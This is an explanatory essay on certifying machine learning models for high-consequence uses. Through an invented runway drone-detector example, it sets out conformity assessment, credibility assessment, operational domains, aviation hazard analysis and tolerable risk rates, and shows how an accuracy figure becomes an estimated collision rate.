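# Certifying machine learning models for high-consequence use: what the process must cover beyond accuracy

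## What certification is, and what model developers measure now

Certification is a formal statement, by a body independent of the developer, that a defined system meets defined requirements for a defined use. In the United States, radio transmitters need it, and public authorities run certification programmes for things as different as meat and amusement rides. Machine learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, now need certification too. Companies already build them into cars, medical devices and industrial robots. In a high-consequence use, where a wrong output can lead to death, serious injury or very large loss, somebody has to decide whether the model may run at all. Developers typically give that person an accuracy figure, results on data they kept aside for testing, and perhaps an estimate of uncertainty.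 This evidence is useful, but the decision depends on how often the system will cause harm, how bad the harm will be, under what conditions it will occur, and who is responsible for it.

### What a certificate asserts

Most certifiers share a vocabulary, which Carnahan and Phelps (2018) set out in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Someone first gathers evidence about a product by testing, inspecting or auditing. A reviewer then decides whether the evidence shows that the product meets the stated requirements, and an organisation issues a statement, called an attestation, based on that decision. An attestation from the manufacturer is a supplier's declaration of conformity, while one from an organisation independent of both manufacturer and user is a certification. Carnahan and Phelps write that declarations generally suit products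 whose failure to conform would do little damage, or markets with penalties and recalls for bad products. High-consequence uses by definition do not meet the first condition, which is the basic argument for independent certification.

Buyers, regulators and the public rely on the statement because they cannot examine the product themselves. The certifier vouches only that the product meets the requirements in the chosen standard, which is less than many of them suppose. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a coffee pot can pass a standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but omits the heating element, and still be dangerous. The certifier does not promise compensation either. The international definition, reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, comes with a note that the assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

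A developer's own test result, however careful, is only evidence towards certification, because no independent party has yet judged it against a requirement and signed that judgement. A benchmark score is even further from certification. A benchmark is a shared collection of examples on which researchers compare models, and the examples are not chosen to match a particular airport or hospital. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts benchmarks with the metrics of safety engineers, who try to measure or control one essential operating variable while holding confounding variables steady.

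Certifying a company is different from certifying a model, though the two are easily confused. In ordinary business, "certification" mostly refers to management systems, according to *What is certification?* (2021) from IAF, the former international association of accreditation bodies. AI has a management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and its certificates go to organisations, as BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* shows for one large certification body. An auditor checks that the company has procedures for managing its AI work and follows them. A company could pass the audit and still ship a model that fails one time in three. The standard's goals and definitions also do not match the quality management system that the EU's AI Act requires, so the European Commission has asked for a new standard, according to its *General FAQ* on AI standards.

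### What developers measure

In an invented example, a drone detector feeds images from a camera beside a runway to a model, which classifies each one as "drone" or "no drone". To build it, the developer collects many thousands of images and has people label them the same way. An algorithm uses most of these as training data, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The developer keeps the rest as test data. Because the model was not trained on the test images, its score on them is a fair estimate of how well it will do on new images, provided those resemble the ones collected.

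Accuracy counts every error equally, but at an airport a missed drone and a needless runway closure are very different events. Suppose the test set holds 10,000 images, 2,000 with a drone and 8,000 without. The detector misses 60 of the drones (3 percent) and raises false alarms on 140 of the drone-free images (1.75 percent). That makes 200 errors, or an accuracy of 98 percent. A second detector with 160 misses and 40 false alarms would also be 98 percent accurate, but it would miss more than two and a half times as many drones. A detector that never reported a drone would be 80 percent accurate.

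Many models also attach a score to each output, such as 0.9 for "drone". Developers call a model calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the images scored 0.9 for "drone" contain one. Raw scores often don't match, but the usual corrections are simple. In Platt scaling, for instance, the developer passes the raw score through a curve with two adjustable parameters, fitted on a small amount of extra data. Choosing that data is harder. The National Academies committee wants calibration to match the conditions after deployment, which the developer may not have seen yet. The committee also finds that people still improvise when calibrating more complex outputs.

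A score of 0.5 can also reflect two different kinds of uncertainty. At two kilometres a drone may cover a handful of pixels and look exactly like a gull. This is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and training on more images from the same camera will not remove it. Or the image may be sharp but show a type of drone that was absent from the training data. The developer can reduce this epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the training data, by collecting the missing examples. *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning*, from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, describes how staff there split a classifier's uncertainty in this way to direct sampling and computing effort at the part they can reduce.

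### Where credibility assessment comes from

Engineers faced an earlier version of this problem with computer simulations of physics. They use simulations partly to judge how a weapon or a reactor would behave in conditions that nobody can test, so they need reasons to trust the output besides direct observation. Over several decades they developed what is now called credibility assessment, the developer's technical case that a model's predictions can be relied on. It consists of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Uncertainty quantification is any method that estimates how likely a prediction is to be wrong, or by how much.

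"Verification" and "validation" mean different things in different fields. Software engineers verify that a product meets its specification and validate that it does its job in its intended environment. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) found those definitions of little use for simulation and adopted ones written by American engineering societies. Under these definitions, verification asks whether the code correctly solves the equations the modeller chose, and validation asks how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. Machine learning developers often use "validation" to mean checking a model during development on data that resembles the training data. A certifier who reads that a model "has been validated" should find out which kind of check was done.

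Oberkampf and his colleagues, all at Sandia, wanted a way to tell decision-makers how thoroughly a simulation team had done its homework. Their Predictive Capability Maturity Model has six elements: fidelity of the geometry, fidelity of the physics, code verification, solution verification (estimating the numerical error in a particular answer), validation, and uncertainty quantification with sensitivity analysis. An assessor scores each from 0 to 3. Acquesta (2024), in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, condensed the levels for uncertainty quantification roughly like this:

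| Level | Typical use | Work on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low consequence, such as scoping studies | Judgement only; single runs with fixed inputs |
| 1 | Moderate consequence, such as design support | Analysts carry uncertainties through the model without separating noise from ignorance |
| 2 | High consequence, such as support for qualifying a component | Analysts keep the two kinds apart and estimate numerical errors; some peer review |
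| 3 | High consequence, with the decision resting on the model, such as certification | Full treatment of both kinds, no significant assumptions, independent peer review |

The elements depend on one another. Validation and uncertainty quantification may score at most two levels above the weaker of the two verification elements, because a comparison with experiment means little if the code might be wrong. Oberkampf and colleagues also strongly advise against averaging the six scores, which they compare to computing a chain's strength from the average strength of its links. Because they expect managers to demand a single number anyway, they ask anyone who aggregates the scores to always report the minimum, average and maximum together.

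The scores measure the maturity of the work, not the accuracy of the model, so a mature assessment can conclude that a model is poor. The designers saw users misunderstand this. In one of their examples, a team goes from 0 to 1 on uncertainty quantification by finding out how much the varying strength of welds affects its results. The predictions are no more accurate than before, but the decision-maker knows more about how far off they might be.

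The designers deliberately left the question of whether a model is good enough out of the scale. In their experience, accuracy requirements shift with budgets, schedules, design trade-offs and the decision-maker's appetite for risk, so including them in the assessment makes the result harder to interpret. They add that a model can be accurate while the system it describes is unsafe. This division of labour is sensible for people who build simulations, but it leaves whoever certifies the system to judge whether the model is good enough.

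### Carrying it over to machine learning

The transfer is only partly straightforward. A physicist starts from equations and uses data to adjust and check them, whereas a machine learning developer starts from the data. Acquesta therefore replaced geometric fidelity with data representation, which asks whether the data represent the population the model will be used on. Physics fidelity became a broader check that the model is consistent with what experts know about the domain. Acquesta also added the explainability of the outputs as an element. Validation and uncertainty quantification were the easiest to carry over. Verification was the hardest, because a learned model has no equations of its own whose solution can be checked.

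Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, offer the most systematic version so far, for models that learn, improve or speed up simulations of physical systems. They make 16 recommendations in four areas: defining the problem, verification, validation, and what they call continuous credibility building, mostly documentation, reproducibility and comparison with alternative models. Their running example is a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. The developer verifies it on simple made-up cases and then fits it to the glacier's present surface speeds. Validation follows, against the past decade's movement of the line where the ice meets the sea floor, and only then does anyone use the model to forecast the glacier's mass in 2100. Data grow scarcer at every step, and for the last step, the one anybody cares about,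 there are none. (Jakeman and colleagues call the fitting step "calibration", which has nothing to do with honest probabilities.)

They call scoring a trained model once on separate test data "insufficient" for verification, because it does not show how the error would change with more data or a larger model. They ask developers to retrain with different samples of the data and different random starting points and to report how much the error varies, because neural networks generally lack the known convergence rates that let a simulation engineer spot a bug when the error shrinks too slowly. For the drone detector, this advice would mean training it perhaps ten times and publishing the spread around 98 percent, which takes little effort and is worth doing. Other parts of the programme fit such a detector less well, because no equation describes what a drone looks like, whereas an ice-sheet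 model has a physical theory behind it and a trusted simulator to compare with.

### Necessary but insufficient

*Toward Certifying Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2024 poster by Darling, Milewicz and colleagues at Sandia, calls current credibility approaches "necessary but insufficient for certification" because the assessments are incomplete and people who are not experts in machine learning cannot interpret them. It also calls existing certification schemes "ill-equipped" for the behaviour of learned models. The team proposed to design a certification process that would assess a model throughout its development and then test the whole system before and after deployment. Sandia continued this work with a maturity framework in 2026.

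The poster states a position and reports no experiment, but its charge of incompleteness looks right, because the inventors of credibility assessment said much the same about their own scale. They did provide for requirements, but only on how thorough the work must be. After scoring a project, a manager can write down the level each element ought to reach and compare it with the score. In their example, a project scores 0 on uncertainty quantification where it needs a 3. A project could meet every required level without establishing how many people the system might hurt.

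Evidence for the second criticism is more anecdotal. Oberkampf and colleagues report that even the assessors were generally unfamiliar with many of the concepts in their table, and that users commonly thought a rising maturity score meant rising accuracy. These people worked on simulation projects, so an airport's safety manager would probably do no better with a calibration curve.

The National Academies committee, working outside Sandia, reached a compatible view of the field as it stood at the end of 2024. It found that machine learning researchers mostly evaluate the model as a component, and that the evaluation is "usually focused on only accuracy for the specific task". The committee calls this learner-centric evaluation. A certifier needs application-centric evaluation, which examines how the whole system, including its other sensors, operators and procedures, behaves where people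 will use it. The committee found that methods for this were "largely a green field".

The National Academies committee compared an image classifier's 97.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a well-known object recognition benchmark, with an error rate of one in a billion, which it describes as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The classifier's 3 percent error rate is 30 million times that baseline. The comparison is rough because the classifier dates from 2019, and a benchmark counts errors per image, while safety engineers commonly count failures per hour of operation. But no plausible improvement in the classifier would close a gap that large, and the committee does not expect better models alone to do so. It looks to the design of the surrounding system, such as a radar that still works when the camera fails. If safety comes from that design, a certifier who examines only the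 model will miss it.

A study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute measured five reliability properties on more than 500 models, using three real-world datasets, and found them largely independent of one another, so a developer who reports only the best score tells the buyer little about the other four properties.

So the safety manager at the illustrative airport, told that the detector is 98 percent accurate, still has to ask:

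- How many drones will it miss here in a year, and how many false alarms will it raise?
- What happens after a miss, or after a false alarm, and how bad can it get?
- Does the figure hold at night, in fog, at two kilometres, or for a drone the developer never photographed?
- How much worse than the test result could the true error rate be?
- Who or what will notice when the detector is wrong, and what do the staff do then?
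- Does the answer change when the developer updates the model?
- Who has checked all this besides the developer, and who is responsible if it turns out to be false?

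## Defining the use, the possible harms and the tolerable rate

Before anyone can answer the safety manager's questions, someone has to write down what the detector is for, where it may run, what harm it could do and how often that harm is acceptable. The developer can draft most of this document, but someone else has to choose the acceptable rate of harm.

### A system in a stated use

The same trained model might be equally accurate whether it is used to sort holiday photographs or to help decide when to close a runway, but the consequences of its errors would be very different. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, therefore want certifiers to examine the "behavior of the application driven by ML models". They describe certification as choosing a property, a target that is supposed to have it, and a procedure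 for collecting evidence.

The result of a certification can depend on whether it covers the training data, the training process or the finished model. In a worked example by Anisetti and colleagues, a program that detects malicious software has to withstand attackers who disguise their code. The training data passed because the check found no planted samples. The training process failed because it included neither of the hardening techniques the check required. The finished model also failed, missing every disguised sample. Anisetti and colleagues would allow a separate certificate for each of the three, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the detector's training data as certified even though the model itself had failed.

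In the airport example, certification should cover everything between the drone and the controller's decision, including the camera and its mast, the software that tracks moving objects, the model, the alarm on the controller's desk and the procedure for stopping traffic.

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, fit this scheme badly because their makers sell them for no particular use. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), a critique of how AI companies have redefined safety terms, lists the absence of "clearly specified claims about the precise intended application" among the obstacles to a common risk threshold for AI. An assessor cannot list the ways a function might fail until someone has said what the function is. An assessor could, however, certify a product built around such a model for one job, such as turning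 a pharmacist's dictated dose into an entry on a form, with all other uses blocked. The maker's general test results would then be background evidence.

Some safety work still belongs on the model itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in an essay that AI safety is not a model property. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts several of their points but defends safety measures at both the model and system levels. That seems right, because fixing a fault in a general-purpose model spares every system built on it. But the certifier still has to find out what the remaining faults can do in the use being certified.

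### Writing down where the system may run

A description of the intended use should fit in a few sentences. For the example detector, it could read: "The system alerts the tower controller to drones within two kilometres of the runway camera, in daylight and clear air, so that the controller can stop take-offs and landings. It does not identify the drone's owner, aim any countermeasure or replace the pilots' lookout." The second sentence matters because people tend to start using equipment for new purposes once it works.

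The operational domain, meaning the stated conditions in which the system may be used, takes more effort. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to define one but has not told them how. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, offer a method from the German Aerospace Center, DLR. It has five steps:

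1. Describe the present system, the reason for changing it, the new system, and who does what. Add scenarios in plain language, including some in which the system is outside its limits.
2. Turn this description into a table of conditions, each marked "include" or "exclude".
3. Break the system's job down into functions and mark the ones a learned model will carry out.
4. Derive a narrower and more detailed domain for each model.
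5. Choose the model's inputs and structure to suit.

For the detector, the second step might produce this invented table, grouped as in the DLR method into fixed surroundings, environment and moving things:

| Group | Condition | Qualifier | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Site | Include | The runway where the camera stands |
| Scenery | Distance from camera | Include | 200 metres to 2 kilometres |
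| Environment | Light | Include | Sunrise to sunset |
| Environment | Visibility below 5 kilometres | Exclude | Any cause |
| Moving objects | Drones | Include | Any type |
| Moving objects | Birds, aircraft, balloons | Include | Any type |

Including a condition commits the developer to making the system work under every combination of the included values. If the developer leaves a condition out, they are assuming that it makes no difference, and Werner and colleagues require someone to check that assumption. The table above has no row for a low sun shining into the lens, so its author has in effect claimed that glare does not matter.

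The model needs its own table because its inputs reach it through the rest of the system. Werner and colleagues defined both domains for a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. The system's domain gives each aircraft's altitude, from 10,000 to 66,000 feet. The model that recommends climbing or descending needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. If each can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet a minute and the model covers the next 60 seconds, that difference can change by 10,000 feet, so the model's domain runs from minus 10,000 to plus 10,000 feet. For the drone detector, "half a metre across at two kilometres" might become "an object eight pixels wide". The developer also has to add conditions that exist only inside the system, such as dirt on the lens or image compression. The model's domain can be wider than the system's in some respects, since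 training on a broader range of data, such as images taken at dusk, may make the model more stable.

(Terminology is a trap here. EASA calls the system's table the operational domain and the model's table the operational design domain. Car makers use the second name for the whole system.)

The model's table has two further columns, one for the sensor that supplies each value and one for how the values are distributed. The distributions should come from the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. In the DLR example the distribution column is mostly empty, because Werner and colleagues expected to complete it once the data had been collected. That is risky because the distribution in the collected data may not match the one at the airport, which is what a certifier needs to know.

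The same mistake can affect the whole domain. Suppose the developer has photographed only four-rotor drones, and changes "any type" in the table to "four-rotor drones". The test data now fully cover the domain, but people can still fly other types of drone near the runway. An exclusion protects people only if someone can recognise the excluded condition and switch to another safeguard. Staff can do this for fog, but they cannot do it for an unfamiliar drone that the detector has failed to report.

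Werner and colleagues allow developers to search existing data for conditions they had forgotten, but not to generate the domain from it. They add that EASA's guidance leaves unclear whether a domain derived from collected data is acceptable. They also examined another published domain for the same collision-avoidance task. It had six attributes where theirs had 16, and it omitted the type of aircraft, among others, so the data could include helicopters without anyone noticing. A longer table can still be flawed. Theirs follows earlier research in setting the pilot's reaction time to zero seconds, which, read literally, excludes every human pilot. The table format also cannot express conditions that depend on each other or change over time, such as "two kilometres in clear air, but only one in haze".

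Some situations within the domain matter more than others. The National Academies committee recommends dividing the domain into an exhaustive catalogue of scenarios and setting a separate error rate for each, because ordinary training gives up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones. The miss rate should be far lower for a drone on the landing path than for one over the car park. The committee also warns that a system that uses machine learning to detect when it has left its domain will sometimes fail to do so. The airport would do better to detect fog with an ordinary visibility meter.

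### From functions to harms

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, and a hazard analysis is an organised search for such states. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, describes one accepted method for equipment on large aeroplanes. The guidance does not cover cameras beside runways, but the method can also be used for them.

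The analyst starts early in the design, before anyone has settled the details, and lists what the system is supposed to do. For each function the analyst asks how it could fail: by not happening, happening late, happening when it should not, or giving a wrong result. Then the analyst follows each failure through to its effects on people, including people outside the aircraft, and assigns a severity class. Each class has a highest allowable rate:

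| Class | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
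| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The class also determines the assurance level, which is how rigorous the development evidence must be. A draft aviation standard sets a maximum assurance level for machine learning.

For the illustrative detector, the analysis might begin like this:

| Function | Failure | Effect | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
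| Report a drone | No report | An aircraft flies on towards a drone nobody has seen | Catastrophic |
| Report a drone | Report arrives late | A pilot close to the ground has to manoeuvre abruptly | Hazardous |
| Report a drone | Report without a drone | The runway closes and aircraft circle, using fuel | Minor |
| Give its position | Wrong position | The controller turns an aircraft towards the drone | Catastrophic |
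| Show its own condition | Camera frozen, screen shows "clear" | The system misses every drone until someone notices | Catastrophic |

A machine learning team working alone would probably have listed only two failures, "calls a drone a bird" and "calls a bird a drone", because those are the errors it measures. Neither covers the frozen camera, because the model would keep classifying an old picture correctly and its accuracy would not change.

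Severity also depends on the circumstances and on what other failures occur. The FAA warns that failures that are minor or major individually can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. A single false alarm is a nuisance, but it is worse when several aircraft are short of fuel, and so is a long run of false alarms that leads controllers to ignore a real one. The analyst may count on people to limit the damage, although the FAA does not accept prompt action by the crew as a substitute for sound design. The analyst must show that people would notice the problem in time, and must also work out what happens if they respond late or not at all.

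Two further rules matter for learned components. First, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. This is a strong argument against relying on one camera and one model. Second, when a system protects against an outside event, such as a fire in the cargo hold, the analyst considers the chance of the event together with the chance that the protection fails. A drone detector is this kind of system, because a missed detection matters only when a drone is present.

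### Where tolerable rates come from

The one-in-a-billion figure, which the National Academies committee used as its baseline for safety-critical systems, came from rough estimates. According to the FAA's account, British officials certifying Concorde in the 1960s put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that system failures should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million flight hours. Adding up every hazard to check this was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic ways to fail and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion per flight hour.

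The figure applies to a single failure condition in an aircraft assumed to have a hundred of them, and its derivation started from the accident record of the time. Using it for a hospital or a factory without redoing the calculation would be a mistake. The FAA does not treat it as a target for accidents, and meeting it is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The agency keeps such figures because, combined with fail-safe design, they have given acceptable results in service.

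Authorities elsewhere set a tolerable rate in other ways. EU railway law, as published by the German legislation site Lexaris, accepts any of three methods for a significant change: following codes of practice, comparing the change with similar parts of the railway, or estimating the risk explicitly. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, uses fixed limits to separate unacceptable risks from broadly acceptable ones, with a middle region between them. Under its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, a risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must therefore keep making improvements until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. If a second camera is cheap, the illustrative airport should buy it even if the detector already meets its limit.

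The risk consultancy Risktec lists the limits commonly used internationally in hazardous industries. The highest tolerable risk of death is one in 1,000 a year for a worker and one in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. A risk below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable for both. The British regulator first chose the limit of one in 1,000 because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced, so this fixed limit also began as a comparison with existing practice. A British account of nuclear risk for the general public, available from the nuclear regulator ONR, accepts that limits vary between industries but says the need to be clear about the risks and their limits is "invariable".

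These are limits on individual risk, the yearly chance that one particular person dies. They can be met even when the risk of a disaster is too high. Suppose the illustrative airport handles five million passengers a year on 50,000 flights, and every collision with a drone kills 100 people. One collision a century would cause an average of one death a year, or one per five million journeys. Someone who flew four times a year would run a yearly risk of 0.8 in a million, just under the broadly acceptable line. Yet it is hard to imagine an aviation authority accepting the loss of an airliner at one airport every hundred years. The authority therefore needs a limit on societal risk, the probability of an event that kills many people at once.

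### Who decides, and whether to compare with people

How much weight to give each kind of risk is a question of values. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found probabilistic risk analysis, thought that in a democracy technologists should only quantify the risk, and elected and appointed decision-makers should then judge what is tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West revive this view to argue that AI companies have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. Their paper is polemical and mostly about military systems, but the division of labour is sound, because a developer who chooses the tolerable rate will tend to choose one the product can meet. The Concorde case fits this division less neatly, because officials chose the convenient hundred without much public debate, but they were at least independent of the manufacturer.

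The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 outlines the safety standard for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain and leaves the detail to a minister. It calls for safety principles that aim to secure a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and an overall improvement in road safety. The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) recounts the long dispute over how safe the vehicles should be. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had offered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone they consulted agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but on little else. When an earlier government proposed "competent and careful", 56 percent of respondents supported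 it and 39 percent opposed it.

People who want a higher standard say that "careful and competent" is not demanding even for humans, that machines can do better, and that the public may reject machines that don't. Opponents reply that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that each year of delay leads to deaths the vehicles could have prevented. The department sided with the opponents in June 2026 and proposed equivalence, which also matches a draft United Nations regulation. It points out that this standard is already above the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It also cites research by Waymo, a self-driving taxi company, that found its vehicles had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles in the United States.

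Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold because AI systems fail in ways that are unlike human failures and hard to predict. Such failures are a good reason to do the hazard analysis as well as the comparison with humans. A vehicle that prevented a hundred drunken crashes but caused fifty of a new kind, all involving children in costume, would beat the human average, yet few people would accept it. The comparison is still useful, because where there is a good record of human performance on the same task, it would be strange to approve a machine that did worse.

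The British proposal has a different weakness, which is that its tests do not produce a rate. The department wants to test for behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, and assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. That assumption is plausible and makes it possible to test vehicles before they reach the road, but without a rate, someone still has to check it against crash records.

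At the airport, the authority cannot compare the model with people. Controllers and pilots already look out for drones, but nobody knows how many they miss, because a missed drone that hits nothing leaves no record. The authority therefore has to set a limit directly.

### The detector's numbers

The invented detector follows each moving object across successive images and gives one verdict per object. The rest of the example uses these figures, all of them illustrative:

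| Quantity | Value | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects tracked in a year | 100,000 | The airport, from a trial of the camera |
| Drones among them | 20 | The airport, from radar, patrols and police reports |
| Missed drones that lead to a collision | 1 in 1,000 | Specialists in flight paths and drone behaviour |
| Tolerable rate | One collision in 10,000 years | The aviation authority |

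Anyone can use these four figures, none of which comes from the model's developer, to work out how many drones the detector may miss. The second figure is the least reliable because it leaves out drones that nobody saw.

The tolerable rate also depends heavily on its unit. If the airport's 50,000 flights a year last two hours each, they total 100,000 flight hours, and one collision in 10,000 years is one per billion flight hours. If the authority counts only the roughly three minutes each flight spends within range of the camera, the same collision rate is one per 25 million hours, forty times the aviation benchmark of one per billion. The number of sites matters too. If 500 airports install the detector and each just meets the limit of one collision in 10,000 years, the authority should expect a collision somewhere every 20 years, so it has to state whether the limit applies to each airport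 or to all of them together.

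## Turning accuracy into risk

The airport authority's limit is one collision in 10,000 years, and the developer's test result is a percentage. To compare them, an analyst has to combine the model's error rate with several quantities that no test of the model supplies. The calculation is a sum over scenarios, meaning the different kinds of situation the system will meet in use:

Risk = Σ (frequency × probability of error × probability of harm given the error × severity)

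Frequency is how many times a year the scenario occurs. If the analyst counts severity in deaths, the sum gives expected deaths per year. To check a limit on one kind of harm, such as a collision, the analyst leaves severity out, and the sum gives the yearly rate of that harm. Misses and false alarms need separate terms because they lead to different harms. Faults outside the model, such as a frozen camera, also need terms. The textbook chapter *Safety* adds that accidents often come from unexpected interactions between parts that each work as specified, so the sum leaves out any scenario that the hazard analysis missed.

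Even a model's error rate depends on the inputs it receives as well as on the model. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a model's probability of failure as the sum of the probabilities, in use, of all the inputs it gets wrong. A model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so the only randomness is in which inputs occur. The same drone detector can therefore have different miss rates at two airports that see different drones.

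### A year at the airport

Suppose the developer tests the illustrative detector on equal numbers of drones and other objects. It finds 98 percent of the drones and correctly clears 99.5 percent of the other objects, so its accuracy is 98.75 percent. (These are verdicts on whole objects. The 3 percent miss rate given earlier was for single images.) At the example airport, the camera tracks 100,000 objects a year, of which 20 are drones, and one missed drone in 1,000 leads to a collision:

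| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed drones per year | 20 × 2% | 0.4 |
| Collisions per year | 0.4 × 1/1,000 | 0.0004, or one in 2,500 years |
| Real alarms per year | 20 × 98% | 19.6 |
| False alarms per year | 99,980 × 0.5% | About 500 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 19.6 ÷ 519.5 | About 4% |

The collision rate is four times the tolerable rate. To meet the limit by improving the model alone, the developer would have to cut the miss rate from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The airport could also work on the other factors, for instance by keeping drones away or helping pilots spot the ones the detector misses.

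*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a simulation of self-driving cars at road junctions, shows how much these other factors can matter. Safety in the simulation depended mainly on the failure rate of the driving policy, the software that decides what the car does. Perception failures were rare in the model, and one led to an accident only if the driving policy also mishandled the same hazard. The result depends on that assumed rarity, so it does not justify using a detector that often fails.

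On the balanced test, more than 99 percent of the detector's alarms were real, but at the airport only about 4 percent are. The detector is the same, but the base rate, the share of drones among the objects it sees, has fallen from one in two to one in 5,000. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to clear about 99.98 percent of the objects that aren't drones, which means cutting false alarms by a factor of 25. Accuracy is no guide here because a device that never raised an alarm would score about 99.98 percent at the airport, higher than the detector's 99.5 percent.

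False alarms also belong in the safety calculation. Each one closes the runway and sends aircraft around for another approach, a routine manoeuvre that still carries some risk. If one needless closure in five million led to a fatal accident, 500 closures a year would cause one such accident in 10,000 years, which is the most the authority tolerates from drone collisions. Controllers who see 25 false alarms for every real one may also stop reacting quickly.

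### From the limit back to the model

An engineer can also start from the tolerable failure rate and calculate the error rate the developer must achieve. Pai does this for a system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. An earlier safety analysis of the system classed a failure of the warning as minor, for which the aviation limit is one failure per 1,000 flight hours. Pai uses the failure budget from that analysis. After adjustments for flight length and the number of signs on a typical flight, the budget allows the sign detector to fail to confirm a sign on 2 flights in 10,000.

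The detector gets 12 images in the time available and confirms a sign if the model finds it in at least six of them. It therefore fails when the model misses seven or more. If the model missed each image independently with probability *p*, the chance of failure would be

P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), for *i* from 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* images out of 12. This reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. So a model that misses one image in ten would be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

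This result assumes that errors on successive images are independent, which Pai acknowledges is false. The errors are related because successive images show the same sign in the same light. If a tenth of signs were faded, a model that missed all of those and recognised every other sign would miss one image in ten, as the requirement allows. But the system would also miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai argues that the assumption only helps to set the requirements, and that testers must check the finished system against all of them, including the per-sign limit, using realistic image sequences. That test would reveal the problem with faded signs if it included enough of them. The per-image figure is a reasonable design target, but a certifier should ask for the per-sign figure.

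The same gap explains the drone detector's two miss rates. The detector has a 3 percent miss rate per image. If its errors were independent, it would miss fewer than one drone in 60 million under Pai's voting rule. It actually misses one in 50 because a drone that looks like a gull in one image usually looks like a gull in the next.

### Averages and scenarios

A single miss rate for the whole operational domain is an average, and it changes when the mix of situations changes. Suppose that 10 percent of drone flights take place at dusk, defined here as the last half-hour before sunset. The detector misses 20 percent of those and none in full daylight, so its overall miss rate is 2 percent, as before. Then a club of hobby pilots starts to meet after work, and half of the 20 flights a year now take place at dusk. The miss rate rises to 10 percent and the expected collision rate to one in 500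 years, even though the detector is the same.

According to the National Academies committee, a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital often makes more errors at a hospital with a different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

As a first step, the committee proposes dividing public data sets for safety-critical uses into scenarios, each with a stated severity of harm. Developers would then train a model to keep the risk below the tolerable level across a range of scenario frequencies, instead of for one assumed mix of scenarios.

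For the drone detector, the limit allows an overall miss rate of 0.5 percent at 20 drones a year. If dusk flights could make up to half of the total, the detector may miss at most 1 percent of them, and only if it misses none in daylight. If the authority cannot rule out any mix, the miss rate has to be 0.5 percent or less in each scenario. The total number of drones also needs a range, since doubling it would double the collisions at any fixed miss rate.

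The committee warns that a single model built to be robust to every mix may be extremely conservative and perform poorly. It suggests research on models that adapt to changing conditions, or on switching between several models. Few public data sets exist for safety-critical uses, so for now a certifier would have to ask the developer and the airport to assemble the scenarios.

The scenarios matter for a further reason, which is that errors do more harm in some places than in others. The figure of one collision per 1,000 missed drones could itself be an average over two areas:

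| Illustrative figures | On the landing path | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Drones per year | 4 | 16 |
| Missed drones that lead to a collision | 1 in 250 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Collision rate if all 0.4 misses a year occur here | One in 625 years | One in 10,000 years |

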